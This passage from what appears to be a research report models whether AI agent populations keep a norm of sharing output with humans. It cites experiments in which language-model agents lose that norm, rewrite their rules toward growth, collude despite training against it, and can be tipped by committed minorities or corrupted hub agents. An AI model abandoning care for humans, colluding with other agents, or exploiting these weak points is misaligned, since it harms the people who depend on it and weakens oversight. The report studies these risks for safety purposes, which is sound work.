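If humans died out, a later return to alignment would not bring them back, so the length of the first aligned period matters more to them than the long-run share. That period can be very long. With 100 agents, a lone selfish invader succeeds about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ tries. If one arrived every second, and enforcers dealt with each before the next appeared, the norm would last about nine billion years on average. With ten agents, an invader succeeds about once in 38 tries, so one invader a month would bring down the norm in about three years on average.

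A larger population therefore reduces the norm's long-run share but lengthens the wait before the norm is first displaced. A norm that is not stochastically stable can still last for billions of years, and Finnveden and colleagues could reasonably call such a norm locked in.

If one selfish invader arrives each day and the norm uses up half of output, about 50 independent agents are enough to make the expected wait before an invasion succeeds a million years. If the norm uses up nine tenths of output, it takes a little over 200. With millions of agents the norm would seem safe, if they were really independent.

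### When many agents change together

Agents that run on the same model are not independent. Chassang does not apply his formulas to this case, but they suggest that *N* should count the units that change and get replaced separately. There may be far fewer of these units than agents.

Suppose a million agents belong to ten lineages of equal size. If a bad update turns a whole lineage selfish at once, and customers drop or adopt whole lineages, the population behaves as if *N* were 10. A selfish lineage would then take over about one time in 38.

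That may be too pessimistic, because customers could abandon a selfish lineage one agent at a time. A single bad update would then make 10 per cent of a large population selfish, well below a third, so the enforcers would almost certainly recover. The danger is that four lineages might fail before the enforcers had dealt with the first. If each lineage has a one per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the enforcers need about a year to recover, this would happen about once in 500,000 years.

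But this estimate depends on the lineages being equal in size. If the largest one makes up 40 per cent of all agents, its failure alone is enough, and with a one per cent chance of failure each year, the expected wait drops to a century. The estimate also depends on the lineages failing independently, which they may not do. Developers may train different models on the same data, an attacker may find a trick that works on all of them, or agents may pass a bad idea from one lineage to another.

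*Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that the standard method, stochastic stability, can also give unrealistic results in games where players can act as coalitions. AI agents could cause the same problem without forming a coalition, since copies of a model may change together without any contact.

### Clusters and small steps

The long waits also depend on every agent being equally likely to meet every other. Glenn Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that change can be much faster when players deal only with their neighbours, because a small cluster can convert the players next to it, who then convert their own neighbours.

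In the farming game, two selfish agents side by side could convert a circle of enforcers of any size, even if following the norm lowers earnings only slightly. In this example, each agent trades with one of its two neighbours at random and adopts whichever type would earn more in its position. An enforcer next to the selfish pair has one selfish neighbour and one enforcing neighbour. It earns (1 − *s*)/2 if it keeps enforcing and 1/2 if it turns selfish, so it turns selfish. The next enforcer then faces the same choice, and so on around the circle.

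Some networks are less fragile. If the norm takes up half of an agent's output, an enforcer does better by turning selfish only when more than a third of its neighbours are selfish. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, an enforcer along a straight border has only one selfish neighbour, so the border holds. The outcome depends on whether selfish agents can become common locally, for instance among the agents of one company that trade mainly with each other.

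Evolution is also faster when a population can move by small steps between intermediate steady states, as Ellison (2000) found in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*. He measures how hard a state is to leave by its *radius*, the number of mutations needed to escape its basin of attraction. His *modified coradius* measures how hard a state is to reach, adjusted for intermediate steady states along the way.

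Simple enforcers can be displaced through such an intermediate state, because unconditional sharers can replace them by drift. In a population of 100, a lone sharer succeeds about once in a hundred tries. Under Chassang's replacement rule, a lone selfish agent then takes over the unconditional sharers about half the time if the norm uses up half of output. Selfish agents can therefore take over through two successive single mutations, each with a reasonable chance of success, instead of 34 simultaneous ones.

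Norm enforcers close this route by refusing to trade with unconditional sharers. A lone unconditional sharer among 100 norm enforcers has a one in 2⁹⁹ chance of taking over, lower than a selfish agent's chance. The long waits in the table therefore depend on enforcers noticing every harmless-looking lapse, because any lapse that partners can't detect could reopen the route.

### When mutations are more common in one state than another

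So far, we have assumed that aligned agents turn selfish as often as selfish agents turn aligned. Bergin and Lipman show that the long-run outcome depends heavily on this assumption. In their example, players earn 8 each in one state and 6 each in the other. The population leaves the better state once about 40 per cent of players switch, but it leaves the worse state only once about 60 per cent do. With equal mutation rates, the population therefore spends most of its time in the worse state in the long run.

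They then assume that players experiment less when they are earning as much as possible. If the mutation rate is *ε* in the worse state and *ε*ᵃ in the better one, the better state wins in a large population whenever *a* is above 3/2. Leaving the better state takes only two thirds as many mutations as leaving the worse one, but each mutation is so much rarer that leaving the better state is less likely.

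Their general theorem shows that if mutation rates in different states can shrink at different speeds, any long-run prediction the model allows without mutations can be produced by some choice of small mutation rates. Mutation counting therefore can't determine which state prevails until someone explains where mutations come from. However, a fixed ratio between the rates doesn't change which state the method selects. If mutations are ten times rarer in the aligned state, 34 mutations there are still more likely than 67 in the other state once *ε* is small enough.

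By the same reasoning, *a* must be above 1/(1 − *s*) in the farming game, or above 2 if the norm takes half of output. If one selfish agent in a thousand became aligned each round, fewer than one aligned agent in a million could become selfish. For a norm that takes nine tenths of output, the limit would be one in 10³⁰, which no safety training could plausibly achieve.

Chassang's method is more forgiving because it needs only one mutation in either direction, so a fixed ratio between the two mutation rates does affect the result. With ten independent agents and *s* = 0.5, the population spends half its time in the aligned state over the long run if aligned agents turn selfish 512 times less often than selfish agents turn aligned. That might be feasible if people kept correcting selfish agents. With a hundred agents, the required factor is about 6 × 10²⁹.

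The aligned state is good for humans, but the agents would grow faster if they were all selfish. We therefore can't assume that mutations will be rarer there because things are going well, as in Bergin and Lipman's example. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) studies the *logit* rule, under which the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with how much the agent loses by making it. The total loss from leaving a state is then the sum of the losses of each agent who switches on the way to the threshold.

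The first agent to turn selfish among enforcers loses about 1 − *s*, while the first to become an enforcer among selfish agents loses about 1 because it gives up a larger income. In a large population with a norm that takes half of output, the total loss from leaving the selfish state is four times the loss from leaving the aligned state, whereas counting mutations gives a ratio of only about two. If agents consider their own growth when they change their rules, the differences in mutation rates make the aligned state less secure.

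### When mutations are not rare

Letting the mutation rate shrink to zero simplifies the mathematics, but real agents will change at some definite rate. Miękisz shows in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that a fixed rate can reverse the result. In the model he studies, by Robson and Vega-Redondo, players meet one partner per round before comparing results. In the stag hunt, two stag hunters in a population of hare hunters may happen to meet and earn 5 each while everyone else earns 3. The others may copy them, so a couple of mutations can start a switch to stag. Switching back takes many more mutations in a large population, so stag wins in the long run when mutations are rare enough.

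But if the mutation rate stays fixed and low and players revise their choices one at a time, hare is the long-run outcome once the population is large enough. With so many pairs, lucky meetings average out, and the larger basin of attraction again determines the outcome. Miękisz concludes that predicting long-run behaviour requires estimating both the number of players and the mutation rate.

Chance meetings would not help enforcers in the farming game, because two enforcers who meet in a selfish population earn 1 − *s* each while everyone around them earns 1. But two selfish agents who meet in an aligned population earn 1 each, more than the 1 − *s* that everyone around them earns. If all agents copied whichever type earned more on average that round, those two could turn an aligned population of any size selfish. The norm is safer if agents judge success over many trades, because selfish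 agents' results would then include the many times they failed to find a partner.

A fixed mutation rate also means that a large population is never entirely aligned. If one agent in a thousand turns selfish each round, a population of a million gets about a thousand new selfish agents per round. Miękisz therefore proposes looking at groups of similar states, such as those in which most players follow the same strategy. This standard is also more useful for humans, who can tolerate a few selfish agents.

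Whether the population can stay mostly aligned then depends on how fast agents drift. Chassang thinks assuming equal mutation rates is probably optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken, qualify or forget a principle than to rediscover it exactly. He allows that language models might sometimes bring back concern for humans, since their training data includes discussions of ethics and charity.

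He does not calculate how much one-way drift an aligned majority could survive, but his fitness formulas make this possible. Take a population so large that luck doesn't matter, and replace all of it once per generation. If the aligned share is *x*, each enforcer invests (1 − *s*)*x* and each selfish agent invests 1 − *x*. Suppose a fraction *m* of the enforcers' successors then turn selfish and none turn back. The aligned share in the next generation is

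*x*′ = (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)*x*² / ((1 − *s*)*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

A stable aligned majority requires some positive *x* at which *x*′ equals *x*. Setting them equal and dividing by *x* gives a quadratic equation:

(2 − *s*)*x*² − (2 + (1 − *m*)(1 − *s*))*x* + 1 = 0

When drift is slow, this has two solutions. The larger is the share at which the aligned majority settles, and the smaller is the tipping threshold below which it collapses. As drift increases, they move towards each other until they meet and disappear. This happens when the expression under the square root in the quadratic formula reaches zero, at a drift rate of

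*m* = 1 − (2√(2 − *s*) − 2)/(1 − *s*)

Above this rate, no aligned majority can last, whatever its initial size.

| Share of output sent to humans (*s*) | Highest drift per generation | Aligned share at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 95% |

Even a norm that cost almost nothing could survive only about 17 per cent drift, because enforcers depend on meeting one another.

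Drift also reduces the size of the shock the population can absorb. With *s* = 0.5 and no drift, an all-aligned population can lose 33 percentage points and recover. At 5 per cent drift, the aligned share settles at 94 per cent and the threshold for recovery rises to 71 per cent, leaving a margin of 23 points. At 10 per cent drift, the share settles at 83 per cent and the threshold is 80 per cent. The margin is then only about 3 points, so a bad update to a model with 5 per cent of the market could be enough to end the majority.

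When drift is just above the limit, the aligned share falls slowly at first. At 11 per cent drift, a population that starts fully aligned is still 78 per cent aligned after ten generations, and it loses only about one percentage point per generation for much of that time. By the seventeenth generation, less than half the population is aligned. Someone watching the aligned share could easily mistake the early, slow decline for a stable majority.

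The limit applies to drift per generation, so the speed at which enforcement removes drifted agents also matters. If one per cent of aligned agents turn selfish each month and the population turns over monthly, enforcers can cope easily. If the population turns over once a year, about 11 per cent will have turned selfish by then, too many for a norm that takes half of output.

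## Rules that relax when their supporters are few, and a test with language models

Norm enforcers who lose their majority almost never regain it. As a remedy, Chassang proposes an agent that stops sharing and stops refusing partners while its type is rare. This agent, which he calls a pragmatic norm enforcer, is called a *conditional enforcer* in this report.

### Three thresholds

A conditional enforcer's behaviour depends on *p*, the share of the population that follows the same rule. It always trades with its own type. It also trades with everyone else while *p* is below an enforcement threshold, which must be at least one half. Two more thresholds govern what it gives to humans. Below the lower one it gives nothing, above the higher one it gives the full share *s*, and in between the amount rises in a straight line. In his numerical work Chassang sets the three thresholds at 50, 85 and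 95 per cent, with *s* = 0.5:

| Conditional enforcers' share of the population | Whom they trade with | What they give to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Everyone | Nothing |
| 50% to 85% | Their own type | Nothing |
| 85% to 95% | Their own type | Rises from nothing to half |
| Above 95% | Their own type | Half |

At 90 per cent, for example, each gives 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.85)/(0.95 − 0.85), or a quarter of its beer.

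Chassang's Proposition 4 concerns a population of conditional enforcers and selfish agents in which mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions. In the long run, such a population of any size spends at least half of its time in the all-aligned state, provided that sharing starts no earlier than enforcement and only once *p* has reached 1/(2 − *s*), the majority that ordinary norm enforcers need. That majority is two thirds when *s* = 0.5, so Chassang's threshold of 85 per cent is high enough. It rises to 91 per cent for a norm that takes nine tenths of output (*s* = 0.9), and 85 per cent would then be too low.

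The proof compares what the two types can invest in expansion at each mix:

- Below the enforcement threshold, both trade with everyone and keep everything, so both invest 1.
- Between enforcement and sharing, conditional enforcers invest *p* and selfish agents 1 − *p*. Since *p* is at least one half, conditional enforcers are level or ahead.
- Once sharing starts, conditional enforcers invest at least (1 − *s*)*p* against 1 − *p*. They are level or ahead because *p* is at least 1/(2 − *s*).

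A conditional enforcer is therefore never less fit than a selfish agent, so at every mix its type is at least as likely to gain the next farm as to lose one. The probability of losing a farm divided by the probability of gaining one is thus at most 1 at each step from one farm to *N* − 1, and so is the product of these ratios, *R*. *R* also equals the fixation probability of a selfish invader divided by that of a conditional enforcer, so by Lemma 1 the long-run aligned share is 1/(1 + *R*), which is at least one half.

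One half is a very cautious bound. With Chassang's thresholds and *s* = 0.5, the formula gives an aligned share of 99 per cent for ten conditional enforcers, compared with 1 in 513 for ten norm enforcers. With a hundred agents, the population is in the selfish state about one part in 10²⁶ of the time.

Most of the improvement comes from conditional enforcers' better chance of retaking a population that has become selfish. A lone conditional enforcer among 99 selfish agents behaves exactly as they do, so selection doesn't work against it. Its type grows to half the population by chance about once in 50 tries, and selection then usually spreads it to the rest. It takes over about once in 56 tries, compared with once in 2 × 10⁴⁷ for a norm enforcer. Chassang also added unconditional sharers as a third type, in a population of 30, and conditional enforcers still held up much better than the other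 enforcers.

### What humans pay for the extra stability

Conditional enforcers survive by giving humans nothing when there are too few enforcers. Suppose a shock leaves them at 60 per cent of the population, and the whole population is replaced each generation. Norm enforcers would be below their two-thirds threshold and would lose. Conditional enforcers would recover to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96, but humans would receive nothing for three generations before getting their full half. If humans have only that beer to live on, they will have died before the norm returns. A stockpile would help, and so would a minimum ration that never relaxes, though the ration would bring back part of the handicap that the conditional rule removes.

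Steady drift can leave conditional enforcers with a majority too small to trigger sharing. By the same method that gave norm enforcers a limit of about 10 per cent drift per generation, conditional enforcers can keep a majority up to about 17 per cent. But above 12 per cent drift, they settle below the 85 per cent of the population at which sharing begins. Between 12 and 17 per cent, they would hold a permanent majority and never give humans anything. Even at 10 per cent drift, they settle at 88 per cent of the population and give away only about 15 per cent of their beer instead of half. Lower thresholds would help, but Proposition 4 requires them to be at least two thirds.

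The rule is also hard to verify, because a conditional enforcer in a minority acts like a selfish agent. It differs in having a clause for resuming enforcement once its type reaches a majority. Losing that clause changes neither its behavior nor its earnings until then, so the clause can disappear by chance during a long selfish period, much as simple enforcers lose the habit of checking partners while no selfish agents are around.

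Proposition 4 also allows only one kind of selfish agent, which trades with anybody. García and Traulsen (2019) show why this matters in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, which studies a public goods game with every possible punishing strategy, including ones modellers usually leave out because they look perverse. Coordinated punishment of cheats emerged, but opportunists and antisocial punishers limited its stability.

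An obvious antisocial type in the farming game is a selfish agent that refuses to deal with conditional enforcers. Such a boycott would harm conditional enforcers while they are in the minority. With a hundred agents and Chassang's thresholds, it cuts their long-run share from nearly 100 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The boycott would tend to erode, because selfish agents that trade with everyone do slightly better than those that boycott whenever conditional enforcers are present, but the guarantee still depends on selfish agents not organising.

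### The farming game played by language models

Chassang also ran the game with language models. In this version, the rules are sentences that a model must interpret. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made all the decisions. He tested each starting rule in ten runs, using the same ten random seeds for every rule.

Each farm's manager has a constitution, a list of at most ten principles of up to 50 words each. This list is also the manager's only memory. In each round, the manager chooses between two seeds and must learn by experience how well each grows, since yields differ from farm to farm. It then reads its partner's constitution, decides whether to trade, and chooses what percentage of any beer to give to humans, in steps of ten. Forty farms change hands in each round.

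A farm's constitution can change in two ways each round. First, there is a 25 per cent chance that the model picks one of the ten slots at random and rewrites it from scratch, knowing only what happened to that farm in the latest round. The model then revises every farm's whole list, with instructions to keep existing principles unless it can merge them without losing information, and to add new observations, especially about seeds. Rules about humans therefore share limited space with useful facts about farming.

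All 100 farms in a run started with the same constitution. Unconditional sharers had a rule to return at least half of their beer to humans and a rule to avoid rotten seeds. Simple enforcers also had a rule to reject partners who didn't commit to returning at least 40 per cent. Norm enforcers had a further rule to reject partners who didn't have selection rules of their own, "including a rule like this one".

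The conditional enforcers differed from the theory in two ways. They never stopped giving entirely, returning half of their beer if their partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent if not. They also didn't know how common their type was. Instead they learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round, and if it was below 40 per cent, they required only that a partner return something. This is more realistic than having agents read every constitution in the population, but anyone who could falsify that figure could switch off most of the enforcement.

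The results, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | Unconditional sharers | Simple enforcers | Norm enforcers | Conditional enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of beer sent to humans (%) | 13.9 (0.7) | 21.6 (1.2) | 26.7 (1.9) | 33.0 (1.6) |
| Beer sent to humans | 2,371 (114) | 3,412 (177) | 3,472 (246) | 4,334 (194) |
| Beer invested in expansion | 14,645 (101) | 12,376 (227) | 9,562 (300) | 8,828 (274) |
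| Total beer produced | 17,016 (34) | 15,787 (72) | 13,034 (173) | 13,162 (182) |
| Trades accepted (%) | 99.1 (0.1) | 91.8 (0.4) | 76.3 (1.0) | 76.5 (1.0) |

Chassang calls the top row the alignment share. It would be about 50 per cent if everyone had kept to the original rule.

The rules ranked as the theory predicts, but some of the differences between them are small or uncertain. Any enforcement raised what humans received by more than 40 per cent. Going from simple to norm enforcement hardly changed the amount (*p* = 0.86), because norm enforcers gave away a larger share of a smaller total. They rejected about a quarter of all trades, and each rejection wasted two harvests. Conditional enforcers rejected just as many but still sent humans a quarter more beer than norm enforcers. With ten runs per rule, that difference is at the edge of statistical significance (*p* of about 0.05).

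Repeats with weaker models make the result more convincing. These models had trouble interpreting other agents' constitutions, so Chassang gave them summaries. He did ten runs per rule with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, he did only one run per rule in each of two versions, which differed in whether the random rewrite could land on an empty slot.

| Share of beer sent to humans (%) | Unconditional sharers | Simple enforcers | Norm enforcers | Conditional enforcers |
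|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.8) | 27.1 (1.1) | 34.4 (2.6) |
| gpt-5-mini, any slot rewritten | 16.3 | 22.1 | 30.2 | 42.1 |
| gpt-5-mini, only filled slots rewritten | 19.1 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 39.9 |

Conditional enforcers ranked first and unconditional sharers last every time. In one case, norm enforcers did worse than simple enforcers, so the case for the stricter rule is weaker in practice than Proposition 2 implies.

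However, **alignment declined under every rule**. Conditional enforcers sent humans a larger share than the other enforcers throughout, but their share also fell. In rounds 80 to 100, populations that had started as unconditional sharers, simple enforcers or norm enforcers all sent humans only about 6 per cent of their beer. The averages in the table mostly reflect how long each rule delayed the decline.

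Sharing declined gradually. Late in a run, many constitutions still mentioned humans or kept a partial sharing rule, but the commitments had become weaker or conditional, or notes about growth and seeds had replaced them. In the mathematical model, an enforcer gives up trades to protect sharing. In these runs, agents were still refusing a significant fraction of trades at the end, after most of the sharing had disappeared.

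### Why the norm collapsed within 100 rounds

Unconditional sharers have no defence against selfish farms, so selection alone can explain their fall. With 40 farms replaced per round and half of the beer going to humans, selfish farms would grow from one to half the population in about 15 rounds.

If invasions had been rare, norm enforcers should have lasted far longer. By Proposition 3, a lone selfish invader among 100 enforcers takes over about once in 3 × 10¹⁷ tries. A run contains about 2,500 random rewrites. Even if every rewrite had produced a fully selfish agent, and the enforcers had dealt with these agents one at a time, the chance of a takeover during the run would have been about one in 10¹⁴.

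But many invaders arrived at once. In each round, about 25 farms had a slot rewritten, and the model then edited all 100 constitutions. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) examines when evolution can safely be treated as a series of separate invasions. This works when the population consists of a single type most of the time, which was almost never the case in these runs.

The critical drift rate is a better guide. Three of a norm enforcer's ten slots hold rules about sharing or enforcement, so a random rewrite destroys one of them with probability 0.25 × 3/10, or 7.5 per cent per round. With 40 per cent of farms replaced per round and *s* = 0.5, a norm-enforcing majority can survive drift of up to about 4.3 per cent per round if every lapsed agent becomes selfish, or about 7.7 per cent if lapsed agents all keep sharing and only stop checking their partners. Random rewrites alone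 cause drift well above the lower limit and just below the higher one, and the second stage of revision can add to it.

This estimate is rough, because a rewritten slot might contain another rule about humans, and the model may misjudge a partner. But it suggests that most of the collapse comes from the imposed rewriting rate rather than from weak norm enforcement against rare invaders. Chassang chose high rates of rewriting and replacement to make the runs cheaper by speeding up evolution. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which rule lasts longer under heavy rewriting, but poor evidence about how long any of the rules would last in agents whose instructions seldom change. Repeating it with a rewriting rate of 2 or 3 per cent would show whether the threshold is real.

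Chassang's own explanation is that a principle is easier to lose than to regain. A model can weaken "return at least 50% of the beer" by adding an exception, lowering the number or merging it with a growth target, but to restore the principle it has to come up with nearly the same sentence again.

Theory supports him on the general point. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that when selection is not infinitely strong, sufficiently unequal mutation rates between two types can reverse any advantage one has over the other, even when mutations are rare. They also replaced the usual assumption of uniform mutation with more realistic patterns in two well-known models of cooperation, and cooperation fell in both.

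If mutations were rare, though, ten conditional enforcers would lose their long-run advantage once agents lost the norm about 94 times as often as they regained it. That imbalance seems quite possible for written principles, but a hundred enforcers would keep their advantage until the ratio reached about 10²⁶. So one-sided mutation explains the decline in a population of the size Chassang simulated only if mutation is also frequent.

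The rewriting was probably biased too. When the model revises a constitution, it sees a history that includes how much beer the farm invested and how many new farms it won, and humans' welfare affects neither number. A model that tries to learn from this history has reasons to favour growth before selection begins.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, found that feedback of this kind can undo training without any competition between agents. They trained a small Qwen model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems on which skipping the tool took less effort and usually worked. The model's weights stayed the same while the record of past results in its prompt grew. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57 to 17 per cent, and its accuracy from 59 to 45 per cent. If agents rewrite their own instructions based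 on past results, "mutation" may steadily push them towards whatever behaviour was rewarded, so their developers can't treat it as occasional random damage.

### Language models often cooperate with each other

Chassang told his agents at the start to look after humans. Other experiments leave humans out and test whether cooperation among language models survives selection. An early one, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had models play a donation game over several generations and let them see their peers' recent behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned much more than Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than GPT-4o agents.

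Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, put language models into seven evolutionary tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most had 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and two copies each of a Google and an OpenAI model. After each of five phases, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The prompts told the models to maximise their own total score and gave the chance that a match would end after each round. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both now old, the share of cooperative moves was:

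| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

At 75 per cent, most matches lasted a single round, so there was rarely a chance to retaliate. Gemini, which cooperated when that was to its advantage, almost stopped cooperating and grew from 2 copies to 16. OpenAI's model had done fine in longer matches, but it kept cooperating in the short ones and was extinct by the third phase, as we would expect of an unconditional sharer. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact counts mean little, but the drop in Gemini's cooperation rate from 77 to 2 per cent is hard to put down to chance.

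In a larger study, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models write whole strategies instead of choosing single moves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, then turned them into code. In each of 500 runs per condition, twelve agents using one model's strategies competed until a single attitude had taken over.

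When all three attitudes started with equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral attitude, which cooperated nearly as much, won most often in the other two. In every combination, aggressive agents that started with 8 of the 12 places took over in fewer than the 67 per cent of runs expected by chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, then, a cooperative minority that starts with a third of the population can still take over, which norm enforcers in the farming game can't do.

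Mistakes weakened this result considerably. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping, aggressive takeovers became more common in all 12 combinations. From the 8-place start, they occurred in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. An accident is hard to distinguish from a betrayal under strategies that retaliate. Enforcers who misread a partner's constitution would face a similar problem.

Results also differ between companies' models. In *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), the same contest with four Chinese models produced a cooperative plurality in only 6 of 12 combinations. This rose to 9 when a different model translated the strategies into code. With a standard prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive agents took over in 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average was 5 per cent for both Chinese and Western models, so the developer mattered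 more than the country.

These games have two players, which makes retaliation easy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who told their assistants to be either selfish or public-spirited and tended to copy users who earned more. The assistants played in anonymous groups and saw only how many members had cooperated in the previous round. In groups of four, between 18 and 56 per cent of users ended up with public-spirited assistants, depending on the game. In groups of 64, only 9 to 19 per cent did, and total welfare fell to between 4 and 23 per cent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best.

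Small groups did better partly because some of them, by chance, contained only public-spirited assistants and earned a lot. In a large anonymous group, nobody can single out a free-rider. The farming game's enforcers can do so because they meet partners one at a time and can read their rules. If AI agents mostly affect one another through shared resources and crowded markets, refusing individual partners may not be very effective.

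### Cooperation between AIs is not care for humans

The two-player results offer little reassurance about an aligned majority, because they come from a game in which cooperators benefit one another. Even a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma has good reason to cooperate if it expects to meet its partner again, whereas agents that feed humans have no such reason to do so. Payne and Alloui-Cros's models were told to maximise their own scores, and high cooperation rates were often a sensible way to do that.

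Cooperation among AIs can also work against people. Han and colleagues put eight copies of another Qwen model into a game in which colluding succeeded only if enough of them did it. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion at first cut the collusion rate from 77 per cent to 36 per cent. But each agent could see what the others had done and earned, and collusion rose again over three rounds. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures discouraged collusion.

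Chassang's simulation shows the same gap between the two kinds of cooperation. The populations that started as unconditional sharers accepted 99 per cent of trades and produced the most beer, but sent the least of it to humans.

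## How committed minorities shift groups of language models

Rules can also spread when agents imitate one another. Imitation requires no new copies of an agent and may take only a few messages, so it can be much faster than selection. It also undermines the calculation of long waits in the farming game, which assumes that agents change independently. If they imitate one another, each agent that turns selfish makes the next more likely to do so.

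If agents copy whoever earns the most, the norm is at a disadvantage, as it is under reproduction, because following it lowers earnings. Under *conformity*, agents copy whatever is most common, so the lower earnings make no difference and an aligned majority has an advantage because it is the majority. Most experiments on imitation among language models study conformity. Researchers let a group agree on something, add a *committed minority* (agents that hold one position whatever the others do), and measure how large it must be to convert the rest.

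### How large the minority has to be

The design comes from research on people. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two random members of a group saw the same picture of a face and earned money if they typed the same name for it. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then sent in confederates who always typed a different name.

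In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, only about 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent were using it. In one of the five comparisons, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 25 per cent from a simple model in which each person picks the name that would have earned the most with the partners they remember. A smaller minority is enough when people's memories are shorter. The researchers warn that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal.

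It certainly isn't for language models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with groups of 24 or 48 copies of one model. Pairs of agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch, and each agent saw a record of its last few rounds. All four models tended to settle on M. The number of committed agents needed to overturn an agreement was:

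| Model | Agreement on M | Agreement on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The threshold therefore ranges from 2 to 67 per cent, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even without a committed minority. The low figures for Llama 3 may be partly because its agents saw only three past rounds, while the others saw five. All four models are now old, so the range is more informative than any single number.

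Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed these differences. None of the models showed a statistically significant preference between the two letters on its first move, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups each settled on M in all 40 runs. The groups' preference came from how agents reacted to mixed experiences. After two mismatches in a row, for example, a Llama 3.1 agent leaned towards M whichever letter it had played first. A developer who checks each agent alone could similarly miss which norm a group will resist abandoning, and how strongly.

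### Where the minority sits and what it asks for

In these experiments, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which a few hubs had many more connections than the rest. To make simulations of this size feasible, it recorded how four language models respond to each possible memory and had the simulated agents follow those responses. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16 per cent when they were placed at random, 35 per cent when they were placed in the least connected positions, and 3 per cent when they were placed in the hubs.

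Counting agents can therefore overstate how safe an aligned majority is, as it did when the agents differed in computing power. If a few agents assign work to thousands of others, corrupting those few could do more damage than corrupting a much larger number elsewhere. The network can also matter when committed agents are placed at random. For Phi-4, overturning the favoured word took a committed minority of 29 per cent when any agent could meet any other, but only 13 per cent when each agent had four fixed partners. Llama 3.1 groups, however, were harder to tip in the sparse network.

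The size of the minority needed to shift a group also depends on which convention it promotes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this threshold in *Indirect tipping* for every pair of conventions within sets of words, colours, shapes and letters. In groups running a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent of agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent.

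Because of these differences, a minority too small to move a group directly from convention A to convention B may be able to move it from A to an intermediate convention C, and then from C to B. Fewer than 10 per cent of the routes through one intermediate required less total commitment than the direct change, but the same few conventions kept appearing as intermediates. Adding a third option, even if no one promoted it, could also lower the threshold for a direct change.

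Flint and colleagues used conventions that all gave agents the same reward, so their results may not carry over to a norm that requires its followers to give something up. Still, there are obvious intermediate steps between preserving humans and abandoning them. Agents that would refuse to abandon humans might agree to give them a little less, and then a little less again. Sharing rules weakened in much this way in Chassang's simulation.

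### When a group has two stable states

We can know how many committed agents it takes to shift a group without knowing whether the group will recover once they leave. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) worked out when it won't recover in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They tested nine models, running groups of 50 copies of the same model on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' current opinions and had to say which opinion it supported. It had no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt offered no reward for agreeing.

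Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group, running from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely followed the same formula:

P(*m*) = (tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1)/2

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own preference, which favours the first opinion when *h* is positive. If β is zero, agents choose at random.

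The formula also describes how the whole group moves. Each step replaces one agent's opinion with a fresh choice, so the balance drifts towards 2P(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. It comes to rest where

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]

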